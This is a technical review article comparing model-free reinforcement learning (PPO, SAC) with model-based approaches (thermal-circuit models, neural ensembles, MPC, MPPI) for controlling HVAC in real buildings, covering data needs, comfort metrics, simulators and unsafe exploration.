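# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning for controlling real buildings: data needs, instability and unsafe exploration

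## Building control as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Since the early 2000s, researchers have applied it to heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), the equipment that controls indoor temperature and air quality, mainly to reduce energy use. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, attribute about 15% of global greenhouse gas emissions to HVAC, along with energy bills on the order of $1 trillion a year. How much energy a system uses depends partly on when and how hard it runs, which the controller decides. Learning to control a real building is difficult because buildings respond slowly, people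 are inside while the agent learns, and the machinery wears out.

### Thermostats, loops and the layer above

An ordinary HVAC system already has a good deal of automatic control. Sensors measure room temperature and, in larger buildings, duct pressure, water temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. A setpoint is the value a measurement should hold, such as 21 °C in a living room. A device-level controller compares the measurement with its setpoint and adjusts a valve, fan, compressor or damper (the flap that regulates airflow in a duct) to close the gap.

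The simplest device-level controller is the on/off thermostat, which needs a gap between its switching points to keep the equipment from rapidly turning on and off. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reports that on/off control usually makes the room temperature swing by at least 1.1 °C, and that a narrower gap reduces the swing but increases switching and wear. Proportional control opens the valve in proportion to the error, which is smoother but settles slightly off target. Proportional-integral (PI) control, the minimum in most HVAC loops, adds a term that accumulates the error over time and adjusts the output until the error is gone. A well-known problem occurs when the loop stays active overnight while the plant is off, because the accumulated term grows for hours. In a simulation by Haghighat Damavandi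 and colleagues, the room temperature then overshot by more than 6 K.

Supervisory control sits above these loops and chooses the setpoints they track. In most buildings this layer is rule-based, using fixed schedules and thresholds. One test facility in the same review heated to 21 °C from 7:00 to 22:00 and to about 16 °C overnight. Another installation opened its ventilation dampers to 45% when carbon dioxide was at or below 750 parts per million (ppm), to 70% between 750 and 900 ppm, and fully above 900 ppm. Such rules are cheap and easy to inspect, but they don't account for tomorrow's weather.

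A learning agent can work at either level. Of the 206 field tests of advanced controllers that Khabbazi and colleagues catalogued, 148 worked at the supervisory level and the rest drove components directly. An agent that only picks setpoints poses less risk because the manufacturer's control logic still operates the compressor, but this also makes control somewhat less precise. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a heat pump in an occupied Indiana house with controllers that planned heating power hour by hour. The thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints in half-degree steps, so the controllers sent it the next planned temperature, rounded, and relied on the heat pump to reach it.

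Claimed savings are measured against the conventional controller, and the quality of that baseline varies a great deal. *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies* (Blum, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Pang, Piette and Zhou in which the same good-practice rules saved roughly two-thirds of the energy compared with poor practice but only 12% to 14% compared with average practice. A learning agent that beats a badly tuned thermostat may therefore have achieved no more than a competent technician could quickly achieve.

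### Limits that protect people, equipment or money

An operating constraint is a limit that the controller should respect. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (Mostafavi, Song and colleagues, 2023) lists a typical set for one simulated room near Denver: 21–24 °C during occupied hours, 15–30 °C otherwise, supply air between 12 and 40 °C, and a fan speed between zero and full. These limits look alike mathematically but have different consequences.

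| Constraint | Example | What a breach harms |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature band, occupied | 21–24 °C | People: discomfort, and illness at the extremes |
| Temperature band, empty | 15–30 °C | Nobody at the time, though the room may still be cold when people return |
| Air quality | Carbon dioxide below 1,000 ppm | People |
| Humidity | An upper and a lower limit | People, and the building fabric if damp persists |
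| Run and rest times | A minimum wait before restarting a compressor | Equipment: wear and early failure |
| Temperatures and pressures inside the plant | Supply air at 12–40 °C | Equipment, and comfort in the rooms it serves |
| Valve, damper and fan range | 0–100% | Usually nothing, since the device stops at its end position |
| Energy and peak power | A tariff that charges for the highest demand | Money only |

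In the field studies of predictive control that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, most teams imposed equipment limits as hard constraints, which planned actions may never violate, but often turned temperature limits into penalties. Most reinforcement learning algorithms do not easily handle constraints, so teams typically include penalties for both comfort and equipment violations in the score. The agent then trades off these violations and the electricity bill according to weights the designer sets.

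### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formulated as Markov decision processes. Time advances in steps, and what happens next depends only on the present situation, the action taken and chance. For a building, the process has these parts:

- The state is what the controller knows about the present. In the simulated house of Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent received 27 numbers every 15 minutes, among them the distance to each comfort limit, the time of day and week, its own previous action, and forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine up to 12 hours ahead.
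- The action is what the controller may change: a setpoint, a valve position or, in that house, the compressor's output between zero and full.
- Disturbances act on the building without asking the controller. Weather is the largest; body heat, cooking and appliances also count.
- The reward is the score for one step.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a representative reward, which in slightly simplified notation reads

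$$r_t = -\left[\, w_E\, c_t\, P_t\, \Delta t \;+\; w_C \sum_{z} v_{z,t} \right]$$

Here $P_t$ is the electrical power in use, $c_t$ is the price of electricity, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, and $v_{z,t}$ is the number of degrees by which zone $z$ lies outside its comfort band. The weights $w_E$ and $w_C$ set how much a degree outside the band counts relative to money spent on electricity.

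The agent's objective is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number of at least zero and less than one, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards, and its effect depends on the length of the time step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a decision every 15 minutes, a reward one day later carries 38% of the weight of an immediate one. With hourly decisions, the same $\gamma$ gives 79%. With $\gamma = 0.97$ and 15-minute decisions, the weight falls to about 5%. This matters in a house with floor heating, where heat that enters the slab at night reaches the room hours later.

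A policy is the rule that maps the state to an action, and learning means improving the policy. To improve it, the agent must explore, which means sometimes taking actions other than the one it currently estimates to be best, to learn their effects. One common method is to pick a random action with some small probability; another is to add random noise to the chosen action. A bad action does no harm in a video game, but Mulayim and colleagues note that in a building it can make occupants uncomfortable, waste energy or strain equipment.

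Buildings fit the reinforcement learning framework only approximately. A thermostat measures air temperature, but much of the heat is stored in walls and floors that no sensor measures, so identical readings can be followed by quite different temperatures. Designers compensate by adding past measurements, calendar information and forecasts to the state.

### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent improves its policy, or its estimates of the reward each action will lead to, directly from experience, without predicting how the building will respond. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are widely used model-free algorithms. A model-based agent first fits a dynamics model, a function that predicts the building's next state from its current state, the action and the weather. It then uses the model to plan, or to generate simulated experience to train a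 policy.

Suppose a heat pump runs at full power from six to seven on a cold morning and the living room warms from 18 to 19 °C. A model-free agent uses that hour to estimate how well full power works at six o'clock. A model-based agent uses it to estimate how quickly the house warms per kilowatt, which also helps it predict what half power at noon would do. Model-based learning may therefore be more sample-efficient, meaning that it needs less interaction with the real building to reach the same performance.

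The dynamics model can be very small. The simplest version in common use treats a zone as one store of heat behind one layer of insulation:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out}-T}{R} + Q_{hvac} + Q_{int} + Q_{sol}$$

$T$ is the indoor temperature, $T_{out}$ is the outdoor temperature, $C$ is the heat needed to warm the zone by one degree, and $R$ is the resistance of the walls to heat flow. The three $Q$ terms are heat from the HVAC system, from people and appliances, and from the sun. Fitting the model means finding values of $C$ and $R$ that reproduce the temperatures in the building's records. Neural networks can also model these temperatures, using thousands of parameters that have no physical meaning.

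"Model-free" describes only the learning rule, and a model-free agent can still need a model for training. Khabbazi and colleagues report that in every reinforcement learning field paper they reviewed, researchers trained the agent in a simulator, which is itself a model someone had to build, before connecting it to hardware. Mulayim and colleagues list one exception, a test room in Leuven whose agent learned from 15 days of live operation.

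Model predictive control (MPC) is the established model-based engineering method. At each step it takes the current measurements and a forecast, computes the sequence of actions that minimises cost over a coming period subject to constraints, applies only the first action, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. In the Indiana house, MPC planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps. Replanning lets the controller correct for a forecast or model that turned out slightly wrong.

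MPC with a fitted model and model-based reinforcement learning overlap, and Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary "blurry". Their own two controllers used the same small thermal model and planned a day ahead. Engineers fitted the MPC's model beforehand, in several steps, and did not change it afterward. The learning controller began by imitating records of the house's existing control, then adjusted its model and its cost weights every midnight. But some versions of MPC also update their models during operation, which leaves little to distinguish the two methods except the research community a team comes from. It is therefore more useful to know who or what fits a controller's model, whether the model changes after installation, and how the controller handles limits than to know which label it carries.

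### Measuring comfort

Energy has an obvious unit and discomfort does not. Simulation studies mostly use the kelvin-hour (K h), which is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour. For a building with $N$ zones, Blum and colleagues define discomfort between times $t_s$ and $t_f$ as

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z=1}^{N}\int_{t_s}^{t_f}\Big[\max(T_z - T_z^{max},\,0) + \max(T_z^{min} - T_z,\,0)\Big]\,dt$$

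A bedroom that spends three hours at 20 °C under a 21 °C minimum contributes 3 K h, the same as one that spends a single hour at 18 °C, although most people would find the colder hour more uncomfortable. Averaging over zones also hides discomfort concentrated in one room. If one room of a five-zone office accumulates 10 K h and the other zones none, the average is 2 K h. In the house studied by Liebeskind and colleagues, the PI baseline accumulated about 59 K h over two winter weeks, half of it within two hours of a change in the comfort band, because the controller had no forecast of the change and did not heat in advance.

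The other measure is the predicted percentage of dissatisfied (PPD), which estimates what share of occupants would find the conditions unacceptable. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025) is the current international standard for it. The calculation starts from the predicted mean vote (PMV), an estimate of how a group would on average rate its warmth on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), given air and radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, clothing and activity. The conversion is

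$$PPD = 100 - 95\,e^{-(0.03353\,PMV^4 \,+\, 0.2179\,PMV^2)}$$

Even when the average vote is neutral, 5% of people are dissatisfied, and when it is half a point from neutral, about 10% are. The MPC in the Indiana house used 10% as its ceiling when setting the penalty for discomfort.

PPD is a weak measure of comfort, although it seems closer to human experience than a count of degrees. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* tested the predicted vote against the largest database of its kind and found that it matched the sensation occupants reported only 34% of the time, with an average error of one point. Part of that error arises because people differ, which no average can capture. Still, the average error is twice the half-point margin that the 10% PPD ceiling allows, so a complaint from an occupant deserves more weight than a PPD of 9%.

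### BOPTEST

Comparing two controllers in one real building is difficult because the weather never repeats. Blum and colleagues created BOPTEST, the Building Optimization Testing Framework, to allow such comparisons in a public set of detailed simulated buildings. Each building has its own weather, occupancy, energy prices and working baseline controller. An outside controller connects over a web interface and can override any of the available signals, at supervisory or device level, leaving the rest to the baseline. The standard test lasts two weeks after a one-week warm-up. Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2025) counted eight test cases in *IBPSA Project 2 BOPTEST*, with five more in development. A frequently used test case is a 192 m² house in Brussels with a family of five, floor heating, a 15 kW heat pump and no cooling. Liebeskind and colleagues used this house with their own comfort bands.

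A good BOPTEST score does not fully establish that a controller would work well in a real building. *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, the framework's official list of measures from the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), covers temperature, carbon dioxide, energy, cost, emissions and peak demand, but not humidity or equipment wear. The simulated Brussels heat pump has no start-up losses, so a policy that switches it on and off all day loses no efficiency. Liebeskind and colleagues also gave their controllers exact forecasts, which are not available in any real building.

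### Three views of the choice

Supporters of model-free agents argue that learning directly from results spares engineers from modelling each building and frees the controller from a model's mistakes. Supporters of model-based learning respond that a building's thermal behaviour is regular enough to learn from modest data, and that a controller that can predict the effects of its actions needs to try fewer bad ones on the occupants. A third view is that how designers define and weight the comfort limits in the problem matters more than which method they use to solve it. Liebeskind and colleagues supply the most direct evidence for this view.

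## The case for model-free agents

The first argument for model-free agents is that they could save the engineering time needed to model every building separately. Kathirgamanathan, Mangina and Finn (2021), in *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, chose SAC because model-based control is hard to extend across a whole building stock. A single heat pump is enough to show how model-free algorithms work, which helps in judging whether they solve this problem.

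In the simulated Brussels house, the agent sets the compressor's power every 15 minutes. In both PPO and SAC, the policy is a neural network that outputs a bell curve over compressor settings. On a cold morning, the curve might centre on 60% power, with most of its weight between 50% and 70%. The agent explores by drawing its action at random from this curve.

### Proximal policy optimization

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a cycle that repeats until the policy stops improving. Each cycle starts with the current policy running the heat pump for a fixed period, perhaps two simulated weeks. The program records every state, action and reward, and how likely the policy was to choose each action.

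Next, the algorithm works out which actions went better than expected. A second network, the value function $V(s)$, estimates the discounted return from state $s$ onward. The surprise at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose that at five in the morning $V$ is −10. The agent runs the compressor at 70%, receives −0.4 for the electricity, and reaches a state where $V$ is −9.2, because the house will now be warm when the family gets up. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the surprise is −0.4 − 9.11 + 10, or about +0.49.

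Because floor heating acts slowly, the algorithm also counts later surprises, with shrinking weight. The total is the advantage estimate:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The sum runs to the end of the recorded period. The parameter $\lambda$, between zero and one, sets how much the estimate relies on the rewards the agent received rather than on $V$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise four hours later still has 37% of its full weight.

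The third step changes the policy so that actions with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely. A large change based on two weeks of data can ruin a policy, so PPO maximises a clipped objective:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

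In this formula, $\theta$ denotes the policy network's weights, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the recorded steps. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares how likely the new policy is to choose the recorded action with how likely the old one was. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If the 70% setting had an advantage of +0.49, making it up to 20% more likely raises the objective, but any further increase has no effect. The minimum ensures that clipping never reduces the penalty for a harmful change. If the advantage was −0.49 and the new policy makes the action 50% more likely, the full penalty counts. Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping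 at 0.2, and −0.39 without any limit on the change.

PPO makes several passes over the same records, then discards them and collects new ones with the updated policy. The ratio is defined relative to the policy that gathered the data, so old records quickly become less useful. PPO is therefore an "on-policy" method and needs a lot of data.

### Soft actor-critic

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed an "off-policy" algorithm, which can learn from experience that any earlier policy gathered. They revised it later that year in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), and the revised version is described here. SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

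$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[r_{t+1} + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$ is the bell curve over compressor settings in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the situations that arise under the policy. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the curve is, and the temperature $\alpha$ (unrelated to room temperature) sets how much that spread counts relative to reward. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary objective. The entropy bonus keeps the policy from settling too early on one behavior. The curve stays wide on a mild afternoon, when 20% and 40% power earn nearly the same reward, and narrows before a tight morning comfort band, when the wrong setting would reduce the reward sharply.

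SAC stores every transition, meaning a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, in a replay buffer. At each update it draws a random batch from the buffer and trains two critics, networks $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ that each estimate the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For a stored transition with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, both critics move towards the target

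$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min\big(\bar{Q}_1(s',a'),\,\bar{Q}_2(s',a')\big) - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big]$$

The action $a'$ is sampled from the current policy, so the target reflects that policy even if the transition is months old. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the critics, which keep the target from shifting at every update.

Taking the smaller estimate corrects a known bias. A policy trained to maximize a critic's estimates tends to choose actions whose value the critic has overestimated. If one critic estimates the value of full power at −8.1 and the other at −9.0, SAC uses −9.0.

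The policy network, or actor, then shifts its curve towards actions with high critic values while keeping some spread. The algorithm also adjusts $\alpha$ automatically. The designer chooses a minimum average entropy, and $\alpha$ rises when the policy becomes too predictable to meet it. For evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues used the action at the centre of the curve instead of sampling at random.

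SAC needs much less new data than PPO because it reuses old data. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to train a robotic hand to turn a valve in three hours, while PPO took 7.4 hours in an earlier study of the same task. They also trained a four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 control steps, or about two hours, without a simulator. But a robot acts many times a second. A house controller that acts every 15 minutes would take more than four and a half years to complete 160,000 steps.

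### From simulator to building

Model-free agents need so much data that they are usually trained in a simulator before they control a real building. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each SAC agent on 1.2 million transitions, equal to about 34 years of heating one house. They ran 128 copies of a fast simulation in parallel on one graphics processor, and training took about 11 minutes.

The simulators vary widely in detail. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists an office whose agent trained in EnergyPlus, a detailed simulator from the US Department of Energy, and a laboratory building whose SAC agent trained in a small network of thermal resistances and heat stores.

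The team then connects the trained policy to the real equipment and decides whether it should keep learning. A frozen policy is easier to check because its behavior stays the same, but it can't adapt if the building's use changes. Fine-tuning lets the network keep adjusting on live data. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest a very low learning rate where conditions should stay close to those in training, and a higher one for a new building or climate. They warn that further learning can also make a good policy worse.

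The team must also choose what the agent controls. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four arrangements: the agent can retune the gains of an existing loop, replace the loop, work with MPC, or choose setpoints and schedules.

### What advocates claim for it

The first claim is that the building needs no optimiser. MPC must solve an optimisation problem at every step, while a trained policy only passes its inputs through a network. Liebeskind and colleagues measured about 22 microseconds a step for their learners and about 4 seconds for MPC on the same processor. Both fit easily into a 15-minute step, so the difference did not affect control in that house. The difference matters more on cheap hardware, or when a plan contains many on/off decisions, because the solver's worst-case time then grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

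The comparison also leaves out the work done before installation. The same team ran 128 trials for each algorithm to find good training settings, and repeated this search for each comfort weight.

Advocates also point out that the reward can take almost any form. An optimiser works best with a cost function that has a convenient mathematical form, whereas a model-free agent only needs a number after each step. That number can reflect carbon emissions, a tariff with sudden jumps, or presses of a complaint button. Zhang, Kannan and colleagues (2019) favour learning a model. In *Building HVAC Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning via Neural Network Based Model Approximation*, they object that the weight on constraint violations needs careful tuning for each problem, and argue that model-free agents need more trial and error than a real system can provide.

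The third claim is that model-free agents suit equipment that is hard to model. A heat pump's efficiency changes with the outdoor temperature and the water temperature, and its fan and pump draw a fixed amount of power whenever the compressor runs. The MPC in the Brussels house needed a yes/no variable for every step of its plan to represent the fan and pump, and it solved the problem again whenever the predicted water temperature changed the result noticeably. The SAC agent needed no such description, because these effects were already included in the electricity use it was penalised for. This seems to be the strongest of the three claims, at least for equipment that is hard to describe in equations.

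### Results in simulation

*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network* credits a 2017 study with the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a variable-air-volume system, which heats or cools each zone by changing how much air it receives. The study used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return of every available action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The team and other colleagues described the method and results again in Li, Wei and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

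Deep Q-learning must compare every action individually, so the team allowed only a few airflow levels and trained a separate network for each zone. With five levels and five zones, a single network would have to rank 3,125 combinations. In simulated buildings of one, four and five zones, under two kinds of summer weather and a Californian time-of-use tariff, the agent cut energy costs by 20% to 70% compared with a rule-based controller. Temperature violations stayed below 1%. The upper end of that range of savings is about what good rules save over poor ones, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

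Kathirgamanathan and colleagues used SAC four years later to choose the cooling setpoint of a 12-storey, 46,320 m² office in Rome. The agent trained on 50 repetitions of April to June in EnergyPlus. In a test on one working week in July, it cut the energy bill from €5,702 to €5,150, or 9.7%, and energy use by 8.8%. Discomfort fell from 0.60 to 0.13 degree-hours, though both figures are tiny. The baseline followed a fixed timetable regardless of price, while the agent learned to cool the building before dawn, when electricity was cheap. A version given only common readings, such as zone temperature, power, price, time and current weather, still saved nearly 9%.

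The same study contains the most optimistic result for learning without long training. An agent that started untrained and went through the three months only once cut the bill by 0.8% while learning and caused less discomfort than the timetable. In the July test week, it performed about as well as agents with longer training. But this required updating the networks at least once an hour, and five other runs, with different training lengths and update frequencies, raised discomfort by more than 150%.

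The team also had to lengthen the control step from 15 minutes to an hour before the agent could learn. The finished policy moved the setpoint back and forth at night, which could wear out equipment. When they moved the single-pass agent to other climates, it did well in Cairo and saved 4% to 6% in Miami and Datong, but elsewhere it saved little or made the building less comfortable.

More recently, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, used a simulator developed at Google to train SAC and a related algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), on a simulated two-storey office in California. They trained the agents on 14 days of July weather, with a reward that combined comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions and had an unreachable maximum of zero. On those same 14 days, SAC scored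 −119.2 and DDPG −115.2, compared with −167.5 for the building's existing schedule. The total penalty was therefore about 30% smaller, though energy use did not necessarily fall by 30%. Both agents also beat the schedule in two-week tests starting in August, September, October and November, without further training.

The team then averaged the DDPG agent's actions over blocks of time to produce a timetable that an operator could read. Eight-hour blocks lost little performance. Even a single average for each week beat the existing schedule, which the team took as a sign that the schedule was inefficient. The comparison shows that SAC and DDPG can learn in this simulator, but it is weak evidence of how much they would improve a well-run building.

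### Someone has to build the simulator

The obvious objection is that if each building needs a detailed EnergyPlus model before training can start, the model-free approach has only moved the modelling work to an earlier stage. Its advocates' original complaint about engineering time then applies to their own approach too.

Advocates of model-free agents argue that a rough simulator may be good enough. *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (Goldfeder and Sipple, 2023) proposes a simple simulator for each building, adjusted to match that building's sensor records. In a test on a 68,000-square-foot building, the simulated temperatures drifted from the real ones by just over half a degree in six hours.

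*The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into the simulator used for the 2025 results. The simulator divides each floor into a grid of small blocks and calculates the heat passing between adjacent blocks. One technician set it up for the Californian office from floor plans in under three hours. An automatic search then adjusted physical constants, such as the conductivity of the walls, to fit two days of July data. On the third day, the simulated temperatures were off by 0.56 °C on average, compared with 1.62 °C before the adjustment.

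A sensible argument for tolerating such errors is that an agent mainly needs to rank actions correctly, and an error that affects every action equally doesn't change the ranking. If the simulated house loses heat slightly too fast, the agent still learns to warm it before people wake, but starts too early.

However, the published accuracy figure is not enough to answer the objection. The team measured it on a single summer day while replaying the real building's setpoints, whereas an agent achieves savings by choosing different ones. The simulator was also too cold around the edges of the building, too warm in parts of the interior, and less responsive than the real building to the daily cycle, which an agent exploits when it heats or cools in advance. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues state that they have not yet trained an agent and deployed it in these buildings, so the objection still needs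 to be tested in real buildings.

A more ambitious reply is to stop building a simulator for each building. In *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) concede that most controllers, learned or otherwise, work only in the building they were made for. They set up a public contest to find one policy that can run buildings it has never seen. Entrants receive six simulated buildings, each with weather from five places, and can generate as many more as they like. The organisers score each policy on six hidden buildings in five other climates, giving it only the floor plan and a description of the equipment. The rules cap computing time at ten times that of a simple on/off controller, which favours a trained network over a controller that plans at every step.

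Success would still depend on a simulator, but one generator could serve thousands of buildings. The contest closes on 15 January 2027, and the organisers plan trials at four real sites afterwards.

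## The case for learning a model of the building

A detailed simulator describes far more of a building than a controller needs. *Gnu-RL* (Chen, Cai and Bergés, 2020) cites a count of about 2,500 free parameters in an EnergyPlus model of one medium-sized building. Running a heat pump mostly requires knowing how the room temperature responds to heating and weather, and the building's records contain much of that information. Supporters of model-based agents therefore fit a smaller model to those records.

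### A house as a thermal circuit

In the Indiana house, a 208 m² building from the 1920s, Mulayim and colleagues used a model that adds one heat flow to the single-store equation. The extra flow runs between the indoor air and the heavy parts of the house, such as walls and floors:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{C}\left[\,Q + \frac{T_{out}-T}{R_{out}} + \frac{T_m-T}{R_m}\right]$$

$T_m$ is the temperature of the heavy parts, $R_m$ is the resistance between them and the air, and $Q$ is the total heat from the heat pump, the sun, people and appliances. Engineers call this a thermal circuit because temperature behaves mathematically like voltage and heat flow like current. It has two resistances and one capacitance, so it is called a "2R1C" circuit.

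To fit the circuit for the MPC, the team set $T_m$ to the average indoor temperature, 20.6 °C, estimated $R_{out}$ from steady nights, and then found the $R_m$ and $C$ that best reproduced periods when the temperature was changing. The results were $R_m$ = 1.06 °C/kW, $R_{out}$ = 2.04 °C/kW and $C$ = 6.5 kWh/°C. A separate statistical model predicted the heat from sunshine and occupants.

Suppose it is 20 °C indoors and −5 °C outside, and $Q$ is zero. The walls and floors supply (20.6 − 20)/1.06, or about 0.6 kW, while 25/2.04, or about 12.3 kW, escapes outdoors. The net loss of 11.7 kW, divided by 6.5 kWh/°C, cools the house at 1.8 °C per hour. The loss slows as the house cools, and the solution of the equation is

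$$T(t) = 11.85 + 8.15\,e^{-t/4.53}$$

with $t$ in hours. This gives 18.4 °C after one hour, 17.1 °C after two and 16.1 °C after three. If the house must stay above 17 °C, a planner can work out at the start that it has about two hours and five minutes before the temperature crosses that floor.

The same equation can be used to compare remedies. One kilowatt of heat for one hour leaves the house about 0.14 °C warmer at the end of the hour. If the heat pump starts only in the third hour, it must deliver 6.9 kW to finish at 17 °C. If it starts at once, 2.8 kW for three hours is enough, but the total heat delivered rises from 6.9 to 8.4 kWh because a warmer house loses more heat. The MPC in Indiana priced electricity at $0.15 per kWh and added $0.80 for each kilowatt of the day's peak. At those prices and equal efficiency, starting early would cost a little over half as much as waiting.

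### Neural networks and Gaussian processes

A circuit with a few parameters suits a house with one thermostat, but is harder to write down for a building where several rooms exchange heat and share an air supply. In *Multi-zone HVAC Control with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Cerpa and Du (2023) used neural networks to model a simulated five-zone office in Fresno, California. Each network takes 37 numbers describing the building and weather, plus ten heating and cooling setpoints, and predicts how conditions in the zones will change over the next 15 minutes. It does not predict outdoor conditions, because the setpoints cannot affect them.

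A network can fit its training records well and still be unreliable in situations that are rare in them. Ding and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same records, starting from different random weights. The two versions made similar predictions for moderate actions, which were common in the records, but different predictions for actions that would change the temperature sharply. A planner using such a model may choose an unusual action because the model overestimates its benefit.

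Their controller, MB²C, therefore combines an ensemble of five networks. At each step, it scores every network on its last four predictions and computes the weights

$$W_i = \frac{1-e_i}{\sum_j (1-e_j)}$$

where $e_i$ is the network's error, rescaled so that the most accurate network has 0 and the least accurate has 1. The least accurate network therefore has no influence on the next prediction, although it may regain some later.

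Jeen and Cullen (2022), in *Zero-Shot Building Control*, had each network predict the next state as a bell curve. The width of a single curve represents ordinary randomness, such as someone opening a door. Differences between the curves suggest that the records contain too few similar situations.

A Gaussian process also predicts a bell curve, but it works directly from the stored records and gives more weight to those that resemble the present situation. The curve widens where there are few similar records. According to Jeen and Cullen, the method works well with small datasets, but its exact computation grows with the cube of the number of records and becomes impractical beyond a few thousand. With 15-minute data, a month provides about 2,900 records, and a full year would take roughly 1,800 times as much computation as a month. The method is therefore most useful in the first weeks or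 with an approximation.

It is also possible to build physics into a network. Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Explicit Differentiable Predictive Control Laws for Buildings*, modelled a six-room Belgian house whose simulator tracks 286 temperatures inside the structure, of which the controller could measure none. Their model estimates a hidden state $x$ from recent room temperatures and updates it as

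$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + f_u(u_t) + f_d(d_t)$$

The matrix $A$ represents the thermal circuit, $f_u$ the boiler and radiators, and $f_d$ the weather. The model's structure reflects known physics, but it has 25,266 parameters, too many to check one by one, whereas an engineer could check the four in the Indiana circuit.

### Searching for a plan

The simplest way to plan with a model is random shooting. The program generates many random action sequences, runs each through the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and, like MPC, plans again at the next step. In the Fresno office, each sequence covered 20 steps, or five hours.

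Random shooting works reasonably well for one zone, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly. Ten setpoints over 20 steps make 200 numbers to choose, and a thousand random guesses are unlikely to include a good combination of all 200. To separate this problem from model error, Ding and colleagues gave the planner the simulator's own future states, in effect a perfect model. The planner still used 4.7% more energy than the model-free agent at a similar level of comfort, because it searched badly.

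They replaced random shooting with model predictive path integral (MPPI) control, a method from robotics that improves an existing plan. The program takes the current plan, $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{H-1}$, and creates $K$ variants by adding random noise $\varepsilon_t^k$ to each action. The model predicts the total cost $S_k$ of each variant, where cost is the negative of reward. The program then updates every action in the plan using a weighted average of the noise:

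$$a_t \leftarrow a_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\varepsilon_t^k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-(S_k - S_{min})/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-(S_j - S_{min})/\lambda}}$$

Suppose the plan begins with a setpoint of 20.0 °C and three variants change it by +0.5, −0.2 and +1.0 °C. If their total costs are 10, 11 and 14, and $\lambda$ is 1, their weights are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the new setpoint is 20.3 °C. A smaller $\lambda$ would move the plan closer to the lowest-cost variant, and a larger one would weight the variants more evenly. After carrying out the first action, the program shifts the rest of the plan forward by one step and starts the next search from it, so a good plan can develop over several steps.

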